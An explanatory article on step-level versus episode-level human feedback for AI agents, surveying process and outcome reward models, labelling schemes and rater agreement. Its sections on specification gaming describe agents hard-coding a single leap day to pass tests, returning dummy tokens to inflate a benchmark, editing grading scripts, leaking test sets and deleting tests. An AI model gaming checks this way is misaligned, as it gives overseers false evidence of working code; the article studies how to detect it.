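# Step-level and episode-level human feedback on the behavior of AI agents

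## What a rater can judge in an agent's work

People can judge an AI agent's work by rating each action, which is step-level feedback, or by reading the whole attempt and giving a single verdict, which is episode-level feedback. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through web pages or writing to customers. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Developers use both kinds of feedback to measure and train agents. Which kind they choose affects whether they catch an agent that cheats, how much the labels cost, and how well training can distinguish useful actions from those that made no difference. People read slowly, so in much of the research an AI model does the rating instead.

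A *step* is one action, such as a shell command or a message, and ends when the environment next responds. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents, ends a step at the same point, with a reward or a response that the agent could take into account. An *episode*, or run, is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of an episode's actions and the environment's responses, often with the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls the episode a "trial" and the trajectory a "transcript" or "trace".

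### One task, five steps

Suppose a booking program rejects 29 February even in leap years, and its owner asks an agent to fix the bug and make the tests pass. Here are two imaginary runs, with the label a careful rater might give each step.

| Step | Run A | Label | Run B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for the date check and finds it | +1 | Same | +1 |
| 2 | Opens the date check and its tests; the only leap-year test uses 29 February 2024 | +1 | Same | +1 |
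| 3 | Writes the leap-year rule into the date check | +1 | Adds a line that accepts 29 February 2024 and no other leap day | −1 |
| 4 | Runs the tests; all pass | +1 | Runs the tests; all pass | −1 |
| 5 | Tells the owner that leap years now work | +1 | Tells the owner that leap years now work | −1 |

The labels follow the scheme in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for which human experts rated the steps of tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects it or turns to something unrelated. Under this rule, step 4 of run B gets −1, even though running the tests is harmless in itself and many raters would otherwise give it +1.

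The step labels record five numbers for each run and locate the problem in run B at step 3. A comparison of the two trajectories records only that A is better than B, even if the rater knows that step 3 made the difference. An *outcome check*, which tests only the final result, passes both runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, writes the score of such a check as $R = V(\text{env}_T)$, where $V$ is the verifier and $\text{env}_T$ is the state of the environment after the last step. The score depends on nothing else in the trajectory, so a developer who trained on it would reward both runs equally.

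Step labels can also miss a fault when it lies in what the agent failed to do. Suppose a run C makes A's good edit and then stops, with no tests and no message. Each of its three steps deserves +1, even though the run is incomplete. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives missing actions as one reason why agents' failures trace back to a clearly invalid step less often than errors in mathematics do. The difficulty also appeared in *trajectory-judge*, where Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the scripted runs of a customer-support agent and asked AI judges to name the faulty step. On 50 runs that broke off too early, the better step-checking judge gave a step number outside the trajectory 34 times. Those answers were understandable, but they counted as misses because the test treated the last step the agent took as the correct label. A person comparing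 whole runs can avoid this problem by ranking C below A.

### Reading the run is not checking the result

Episode-level feedback and an outcome check both give one judgement per run, but the episode-level rater reads the trajectory. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged each run of agents that operate a computer. Each annotator went through all the screenshots, thoughts and actions before giving a verdict. They counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the environment, although an outcome check would have passed it. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts rated whole runs of web agents on success and also noted unintended side effects and needless repetition.

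Two studies have estimated how often a good result hides a bad run, though neither used human raters. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used a program to score 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests, comparing each with other passing runs of the same task. It classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", marked by blind retries, missing verification or edits that undid earlier progress. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) had an AI judge read full transcripts of customer-service tasks and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Both results depend heavily on how strictly the researchers defined a bad run. Cao and colleagues rejected a run if it failed any one of six criteria, and the 10.7% in *AgentLens* would change with the cutoff on a quality score.

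The usual terms, "process" and "outcome" supervision, don't make clear how much of a run the judge examined. Process reward models predict step labels, and outcome reward models predict whether the final result is right. But in *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) apply "outcome reward model" to a judge that goes through the whole trajectory of a computer-using agent. Fan and colleagues describe training on outcome rewards as trajectory-level supervision, though such a reward need not involve anyone reading a trajectory. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), "outcome supervision" means that the learner sees every intermediate state but only the result is labeled. So when researchers claim that process feedback beats outcome feedback, readers need to check what the outcome feedback was. If it was a check of the final answer, the finding doesn't show whether step labels would also beat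 feedback from a person who reads the whole run.

A rater can also read a whole run and judge only its result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert annotator examined the agent's actions, thoughts and screenshots but deliberately labelled only the outcome. One practical reason to prefer outcome labels is that the paper's automatic verifier agreed more closely with human labels on outcome than on process in all three settings. The paper attributes this to process being more subjective.

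### Four choices

"Step-level" and "episode-level" describe only how much of an agent's work a rater judges at once. *The Critical Horizon* also defines labels at intervals of *k* steps. Raters don't have to label every step. The Youtu-Agent Team had annotators pick out the steps that mattered most, and deliberately collected bad steps from successful runs and good steps from failed ones, since a run's success does not determine whether a given step was right.

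A rater labelling one step of a run might see only that step, everything up to it, or the complete trajectory. The experts in Fan and colleagues' study saw the complete trajectory. Context can change how a step is classified. Sahoo and colleagues point out that opening a test file counts as exploration before an edit and can count as verification afterwards.

In an experiment with a single AI model, Mohammadi separated the effect of what the judge could see from the effect of its instructions. Some of the planted faults did not change the agent's final reply. For example, a customer who is refunded the right amount sees the same reply whether or not the agent first checked that the order was eligible. Each fault had a matching clean run, and the measure was the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its rate on the clean ones.

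- Given only the request and the reply, the judge scored zero. It had to, since the two inputs were identical.
- Given every step and told to check each one, it scored +1.00, a perfect separation.
- Given every step but told to judge only the reply, it scored +0.69.

The judge needed to see the steps here, and the question it was asked also mattered. Any judge limited to the input that produced the zero would also score zero. The other two scores come from one mid-sized model at one simulated support desk, and a human rater might do better or worse.

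A rater can judge a step before its consequences are visible (a *foresight rating*) or afterwards (a *hindsight rating*). The Youtu-Agent Team define a correct step as one that raises the probability of success. The step is judged with the next screen in view, so the rating uses one step of hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues want training to use foresight, so that approval depends on whether the action seems good to the overseer and never on what it led to in the environment. Hindsight gives the rater more information, but the agent may have influenced that information. In run B, a rater who glances at step 3 and then sees all the tests pass at step 4 may well rate the edit too highly.

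The last choice concerns training and not the rater at all. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward actions that earn reward, the training signal for step $i$ includes the rewards that come later:

$$G_i = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. The *optimization horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards count. Depending on the horizon, the same labels from the same rater can push a step in opposite directions. If we use run B's labels as rewards and set $\gamma = 1$, step 1, the harmless search, receives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, even though the rater approved of it. If the horizon covers only the current step, it receives +1. Real training methods usually compare such sums with an average over other runs, which shifts the numbers.

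Even when raters label every step, training may still optimize the total reward over an episode. A large reward at the end can then reinforce a dubious step near the beginning. Farquhar and colleagues saw agents learn to exploit this under ordinary training, even with a reward on every step.

### Specification gaming

An agent engages in *specification gaming* when it earns a high score in a way the people who set the task would reject if they understood it. Many writers call this reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates that term with what a model learns to exploit during training, and uses "specification gaming" for a finished model exploiting the flaws of a task. In one example that Li and colleagues collected, an agent had to make a language model serve requests faster. It raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens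 (pieces of text) per second by returning dummy tokens during the benchmark, so the measurement was accurate but the work was worthless. Gaming depends on how the agent got its score, so, as Li and colleagues argue, one can judge it only from the trajectory.

Clumsy work is not gaming, and most of what makes a "lucky pass" is clumsiness. Nor is every surprise. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. It failed the test as written and got the customer a better solution. (The airline might see it differently, which is rather the point: the definition turns on whose approval counts.)

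What a rater needs to know in order to recognize gaming divides it into three kinds.

- *Single-step gaming* is visible to a competent rater from one step alone: an agent edits the grading script so that it keeps the best of several results instead of their average.
- *Context-dependent gaming* sits in one step, but recognizing it takes knowledge of other steps or of how the task is scored: an agent adds a file to its training data, and the file is the held-out test set.
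- *Aggregate gaming* consists of steps that would each be acceptable alone: over a long session an agent deletes five outdated-looking tests, each for a fair reason, and no test of leap years remains.

The last two categories both require a view of more than one step, but learning where the training file came from reveals a defect that was in that step all along, while learning about the other four deletions reveals no hidden defect in the fifth. The classification also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent deletes all five tests with one command, a rater can see all the deletions in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

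They also define *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient. Aggregate gaming is similar, but it is defined by what a rater could object to, not by how the steps earn the reward.

Reward hacking that requires several steps is often also hacking that a rater can recognize only by seeing several steps, but there are exceptions both ways. For example, an agent might copy the answer key into its own folder at step 2 and read its answers from there at step 5. This is multi-step reward hacking because the agent needed both steps, yet a rater who saw only the copying would reject it. Another agent might submit the same unchanged work to an erratic grader thirty times, until it passes. A rater would find any one submission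 acceptable and could object only to the thirty together. But the passing submission earned the score without help from the other twenty-nine, so no two submissions were jointly necessary.

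## Human step labels in mathematical reasoning

Two studies of mathematical reasoning, from 2022 and 2023, established the usual way to collect human step labels and train on them. In mathematics, a step is one line of a written solution. The model writes line after line until it states an answer, with no response from an environment along the way.

### Marking the first mistake

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it stated something incorrect, or if reaching the right solution would require undoing it. The researchers treated all steps before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and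 all later ones as incorrect. They accepted 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualifying test, and later discarded the work of four whose marks often differed from those of other annotators. They kept 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

From these labels they trained a process reward model (PRM), and from checks of the final answer an outcome reward model (ORM). Both output a probability $p_i$ after each step $i$ of a solution with $K$ steps. Training pushes each probability toward a target $y_i$ by minimizing

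$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The PRM and the ORM differ only in their training targets. If the first mistake is at step $m$, the PRM's target is 1 for every step before $m$ and 0 from step $m$ on. The ORM's target at every step is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. So if a solution makes its first mistake at step 6 and reaches a wrong answer, the ORM is trained to score the five correct steps before it as 0.

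The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 96 sampled solutions. They also used them to choose text for further training of the solution-writing model, a simple form of reinforcement learning. With the PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human raters found a flawed step.

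| Training of the solution-writing model | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
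| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Supervising final answers and supervising reasoning steps led to similar final-answer accuracy. However, Uesato and colleagues report a reasoning error rate of 12.4% for the best method trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Training on final answers doesn't penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. In one of their examples, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the correct answer of 12.

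Step labels do not account for all of that gap. The model with the 12.4% rate had seen only five worked examples, while the model with the 3.8% rate had first trained on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Training on those same solutions and then on final answers reduced flawed reasoning to 3.7%. A cleaner test of the labels is to replace the ORM with the PRM while keeping the solution-writing model fixed, which reduced flawed reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%.

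The disagreement between raters is much larger than that difference. The percentages are averages, and each range runs from the share of solutions that both raters rejected to the share that at least one rejected. In the training data, annotators agreed closely on where a solution first went wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When raters judged whether a solution with a right answer contained any mistake, kappa was only 0.34. They still agreed 87% of the time, but a kappa that low implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, but a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Gaming is a subtle problem of this kind, in which an agent reaches a good result by a bad route.

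Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%), the kind it was trained on. The researchers suspect that recognizing sound steps was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. This would also explain why training on the ORM's scores, without human step labels, cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

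### 800,000 labels and a stand-in rater

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model, GPT-4, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. They also had far more labels. PRM800K, which they released, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also made progress toward the solution. All other steps were negative. The main text describes neutral a little differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion. Labelers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them toward one route. The main phase made labeling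 more efficient by having labelers stop at the first negative step and by showing them mostly solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly despite a wrong answer.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i$$

A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, which is treated as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise good solution a low score. The product also slightly penalizes longer solutions. Counting neutral steps as positive worked best, though the alternatives were less than one percentage point worse.

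The test used 500 problems kept out of training. For each problem, the generator, the model that writes solutions, produced 1,860 attempts, and the PRM picked the attempt it scored highest. That attempt had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the easiest MATH problems, the PRM's accuracy held steady as the number of attempts grew, while the ORM's fell slightly because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it scores highly.

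None of this isolates the effect of the labels, since the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and was a random sample, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing failures. A fair comparison meant labeling the same solutions in several ways, and paying people to do that would have cost too much. So the researchers let their large PRM stand in for the human labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

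- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- a single verdict on the solution, which was "right" only if the large PRM accepted every step
- a check of the final answer

Step verdicts gave the best selections at every amount of data, and single verdicts beat answer checks.

The experiment is more useful than the well-known 78.2% result because its single verdict on each solution is close to episode-level feedback, which many comparisons of "process" with "outcome" supervision lack. Both the single verdicts and the step labels came from the same judgements by the same rater. The step labels added only the location of the first mistake, and this was enough for them to give better results. But the rater was an AI model, and it never had to say which of two solutions was better, as people often do when they compare whole runs.

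Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier tie to scale. In their own curves, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision also perform about equally.

The researchers did not train any generator by reinforcement learning. Their reward models chose from a fixed pool of solutions, and the researchers scored each choice by its final answer alone. They argue that process supervision is the safer method because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. That may be right, but the experiment could not show it, because a generator that never trains on a reward cannot learn to exploit it.

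### Labels estimated from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon found a substitute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which the right answer is still within reach. To label step $i$, a model finishes the solution $N$ times from that point, and a program compares the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The label can be the share that match, or simply whether any of them did:

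$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained generators by reinforcement learning with a reward after every step, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. One small model, Mistral-7B, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM's reward at the end instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore had a modest advantage, even though no person had rated the steps.

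Sampling from every step is slow. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) sped it up by using binary search to find the first mistake. They start at the middle of the solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the mistake must come later, and if none does, it probably came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the mistake in a 16-step solution with four rounds of sampling instead of 16. The method produced 1.5 million labels without human help.

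A continuation label predicts whether a model will reach the right answer from a given step, whereas a human label records whether the step itself is correct. These can differ because a capable model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a sound step. Measuring how much this matters requires solutions in which people have located the mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplied 3,400 of them, and annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the earliest error in each. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still had to discard about 30% of the solutions under review, mostly because no three annotators agreed, even with up to five per solution.

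ProcessBench also shows that checking only the final answer would often reward flawed reasoning on hard problems, though seldom on grade-school ones. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% had a flawed step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 18.8% did on MATH. On two collections that reach Olympiad level, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and newer models may do better.

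Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on step labels from three sources. They tested how well each model located the first error in ProcessBench solutions and how well it chose the best of eight solutions on seven other test sets. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

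| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Locating the first error | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best result at finding mistakes and the worst at picking answers, though the differences in the last column are small and a plain majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test rewards. Choosing from eight solutions is scored only on the final answer, so a reward model loses points when it correctly marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels located the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.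 Judging reward models by the answers they pick therefore tends to favor those that tolerate faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct.

The comparison of the three kinds of labels isn't perfectly fair. The continuation labels and the AI judge's labels covered the same solutions, but the human labels covered different solutions, written by a different model.

Human labels did not keep their lead as training data. Zhang and colleagues next kept only solutions where the continuations and the AI judge placed the error at the same step. A reward model trained on these scored 73.5 at locating errors, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K. The gap may partly reflect limits of PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) points out that PRM800K's labelers had to agree with the researchers' labels only 75% of the time, and infers that up to a quarter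 of the dataset could be noisy. This reads too much into the figure, which was the threshold for accepting labelers, not a measured error rate. Lightman and colleagues also kept testing labelers as they worked and removed those whose quality slipped.

### Answer checks and model graders

By early 2025 the most visible work on reasoning had moved away from step rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them, because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and the correctness of intermediate steps was hard to judge. The company also held that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it complicates the work. Reward hacking can affect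 any learned reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it happening with a model that scored whole responses for helpfulness.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) returned to human step labels in *Hard2Verify* because a proof has no final answer to check. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of the time had written to recent, mostly open-ended competition problems. A step passed only if it was correct and sufficiently justified, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake failed. Under these rules, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps passed, and four of its 72 solutions were flawless.

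Pandit and colleagues then had 29 AI graders judge the same steps. The PRM that did best on ProcessBench, scoring 78.3 at finding the first error, scored only 37.3 on these steps. Weak graders failed mainly by marking almost every step correct. GPT-5, a general model prompted to grade, did best, scoring 69.7 at finding the first error and 85.8 at judging individual steps. So by late 2025, a strong general model judged steps better than the specialized reward models that had grown out of PRM800K.

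In work from 2026, people mostly help train and test automatic graders and handle the cases the graders can't settle. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) grades proofs with an automatic verifier trained on a large set of expert annotations. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the human labels of Hard2Verify as its test. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), models filter out invalid solutions so that scarce experts read only the remaining candidates. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses neither human labels nor repeated continuations, and reports better reward models than those trained on continuation labels.

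Expert judgement is still useful. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that automatically generated step labels can still lag behind human ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a model-run checker on 21 research-grade proofs that experts had already judged. The checker failed to verify only three of the valid proofs. The flawed proofs that gave it trouble presented false and unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, as an author trying to get past a grader might do.

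### Why mathematics is a favorable case

Lightman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how far their results would generalize beyond mathematics. Two years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2025) still called it an open question whether step supervision also works in fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut. For agents, this raises the questions of which features of a written proof made step labels work and whether an agent's run has them.

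A proof is right if every step is right, which justifies multiplying the step probabilities and lets a labeler stop at the first mistake. This doesn't hold for agents, whose runs can succeed despite a wrong step or fail without an obvious one. An agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and corrects itself has lost almost nothing. A labeler who stopped at the typo would throw away the rest of a good run, and a product of step scores would lower the run's score for a mistake that no longer matters. Fan and colleagues' rule, under which labels recover once the agent corrects its mistake, is a sensible fix. Failures without an obvious wrong step are harder to handle. If a proof leaves out a needed case, some later line doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and the labeler can reject that line. An agent that edits the code and never runs the tests may leave no such step to reject.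 And when an agent deletes five tests, each for a fair reason, the step scores and their product can all be high even if deleting all five was a mistake.

In mathematics, a bad step usually hurts the result, at least on easier problems. Uesato and colleagues expect this not to hold elsewhere, and give the example of an assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Similarly, when an agent hard-codes one leap day, that bad step is what makes the tests pass. This is a reason to doubt that an agent's outcome reward model would drift toward human step labels as theirs did. If special-casing reliably passes the tests, a model trained to predict passing tests will learn to score it highly.

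**The entire state of a mathematical solution is the text written so far.** A labeler can read it a year later with the same evidence, and a program can restart from any line any number of times, which is all that the continuation methods require. To restart an agent from its twentieth step, a developer must restore the files, the database and any open web pages as they were at that moment. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. The harm from such a step remains even if the agent later changes course, whereas a wrong line in a proof does no harm once the author drops it.

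An agent with access to its own grading script can alter it, and the outcome check then stops being independent evidence. The mathematical studies had no reason to deal with this problem. Their reward models were sometimes wrong, but a solution to a word problem can't change the reward model or the answer key.

A rater can judge a proof from its text alone, because the author's reason for writing a line has no bearing on whether the line is valid. Even so, a rater who reads only as far as the current step can miss an error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe steps that look well supported by the earlier text and whose faults appear only when the next step builds on them. They prove that no check confined to earlier text can always find the point where such a fault first shows. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions,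 but it means that foresight ratings, which are made without reading later steps, can miss errors even in written reasoning. A rater with the complete solution can catch these errors by reading on.

A person rating an agent's steps may not be able to find an error by rereading the trajectory, as a mathematician can by rereading a proof. For example, the trajectory may record the command that added a file to the training data, and perhaps the file's name, without recording that the file is the held-out test set. The rater needs that fact to see that the step is unacceptable.

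## Rating the single actions of tool-using agents

People who label an agent's steps need rules for situations that seldom arise in written proofs, such as a web page that fails to load or a mistake that the agent later repairs. Fan and colleagues wrote such rules for *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of 1,000 trajectories in which human experts labeled all 8,509 steps. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (requests that require a series of software function calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a company's policies).

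### Three labels and a rule for mistakes

A step earns +1 if, for example, it calls the right tool, reads the output correctly or repairs an earlier mistake. It gets −1 for misreading a result, inventing evidence, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged. The neutral label, 0, covers reasonable steps that achieve little, such as restating a plan or opening a valid web address that returns an error. Fan and colleagues included it because agents often have to discover the limits of their environment by trial and error. With only two labels, raters would have to either penalize a sensible search that found nothing or credit it as progress.

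Steps that follow a mistake are hard to label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on reward models for reasoning, treats the correctness of a single step as ill-defined after an error, since the step inherits that error. It therefore labels the whole solution up to each point, so an error counts against every later label, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues. Fan and colleagues also carry errors forward, but their rule lets an agent recover.

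To see how the rules would apply to a run, suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a kettle and change the delivery address on another order. The shop accepts returns for 30 days.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the kettle order; the database times out | 0 | A reasonable attempt that failed for outside reasons |
| 2 | Finds the order through the customer's email address; the kettle arrived 41 days ago | +1 | Obtains a fact the task needs |
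| 3 | Tells the customer that the kettle qualifies for a refund | −1 | Misapplies the 30-day limit |
| 4 | Asks which card should receive the refund | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Changes the address on the other order | +1 | Has nothing to do with the mistake |
| 6 | Explains that the kettle is too old to return and withdraws the offer | +1 | Corrects the mistake |

The question at step 4 would be sensible on its own, but the rule keeps it from earning credit for advancing a refund that the shop doesn't allow.

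Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, used a different standard. They had people label all 5,634 steps in 278 runs of agents operating computers and phones. Raters marked a step wrong only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result. A detour or an overlooked warning counted as correct if the agent recovered from it. About 500 steps (9%) were wrong by this standard, compared with roughly a third in *AgentProcessBench*, as calculated from its published shares. The two error rates measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The tasks and agents also differed, so the rules may explain only part of the gap.

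When errors are carried forward, the ratings depend heavily on which step a rater marks as the first error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first warning at step 23. In hindsight, step 2 was a mistake, so it gets −1, and so do some twenty later steps. A rater who considers only what the agent could have known at the time might accept the command and then find nothing to mark for many steps. Such delays are common. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16.

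Fan and colleagues instruct AI raters to judge each step only by the information available at that point. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only from what follows. Human raters who see the complete trajectory also can't easily ignore how it ended.

### How closely raters agreed

Two experts labeled each trajectory independently and settled their differences by discussion. All had a degree in computer science and at least a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test. Before discussion, they gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. The formula for kappa is:

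$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The published figures imply that $p_e$ was about 0.53, so the experts achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement above that level.

This is much higher than the 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues found when raters checked correct mathematics answers for any flaw in the reasoning. It is also close to human agreement on a simpler question about whole runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether computer-use agents had fully completed their tasks, and kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across three agents. But the step labels are not independent. Two raters who agree on where a mistake began will usually agree on the steps that depend on it, so one shared judgement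 can produce a long string of matching labels, and one disagreement can produce a string of mismatches.

The experts also had help. After pilot studies showed that raters often disagreed on web research and customer service, Fan and colleagues gave annotators official solutions and step labels from three AI models, with instructions to verify every step themselves. This might have drawn the two experts toward the same answers. The researchers give two reasons for thinking it did not do so to any great extent:

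- The final human labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.
- A separate group labeled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

The second result is reassuring, because people working without the models' labels came much closer to the original labels than any of the models did. But agreement was five points lower without the models' labels, as we would expect if those labels had led the original experts to agree more often. The comparison is also uneven, since 89.1% is agreement between two individuals and 84.06% is agreement with labels settled by discussion. A fresh group that did see the models' labels would have been a better baseline. Fan and colleagues plausibly conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier, but the results are also consistent with a modest bias.

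Zhao and colleagues relied more heavily on a model. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each draft against the full trajectory and finalized every label. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels, but starting from the same draft may have raised it.

### Good steps in bad runs

The labels show how often good runs contain bad steps and bad runs contain good ones.

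| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% |

Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, so they contained about one wrong step each. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where 71% of 610 successful runs recovered from at least one error. Rejecting a run for a single wrong step, as is done in mathematics, would discard most of these successful runs.

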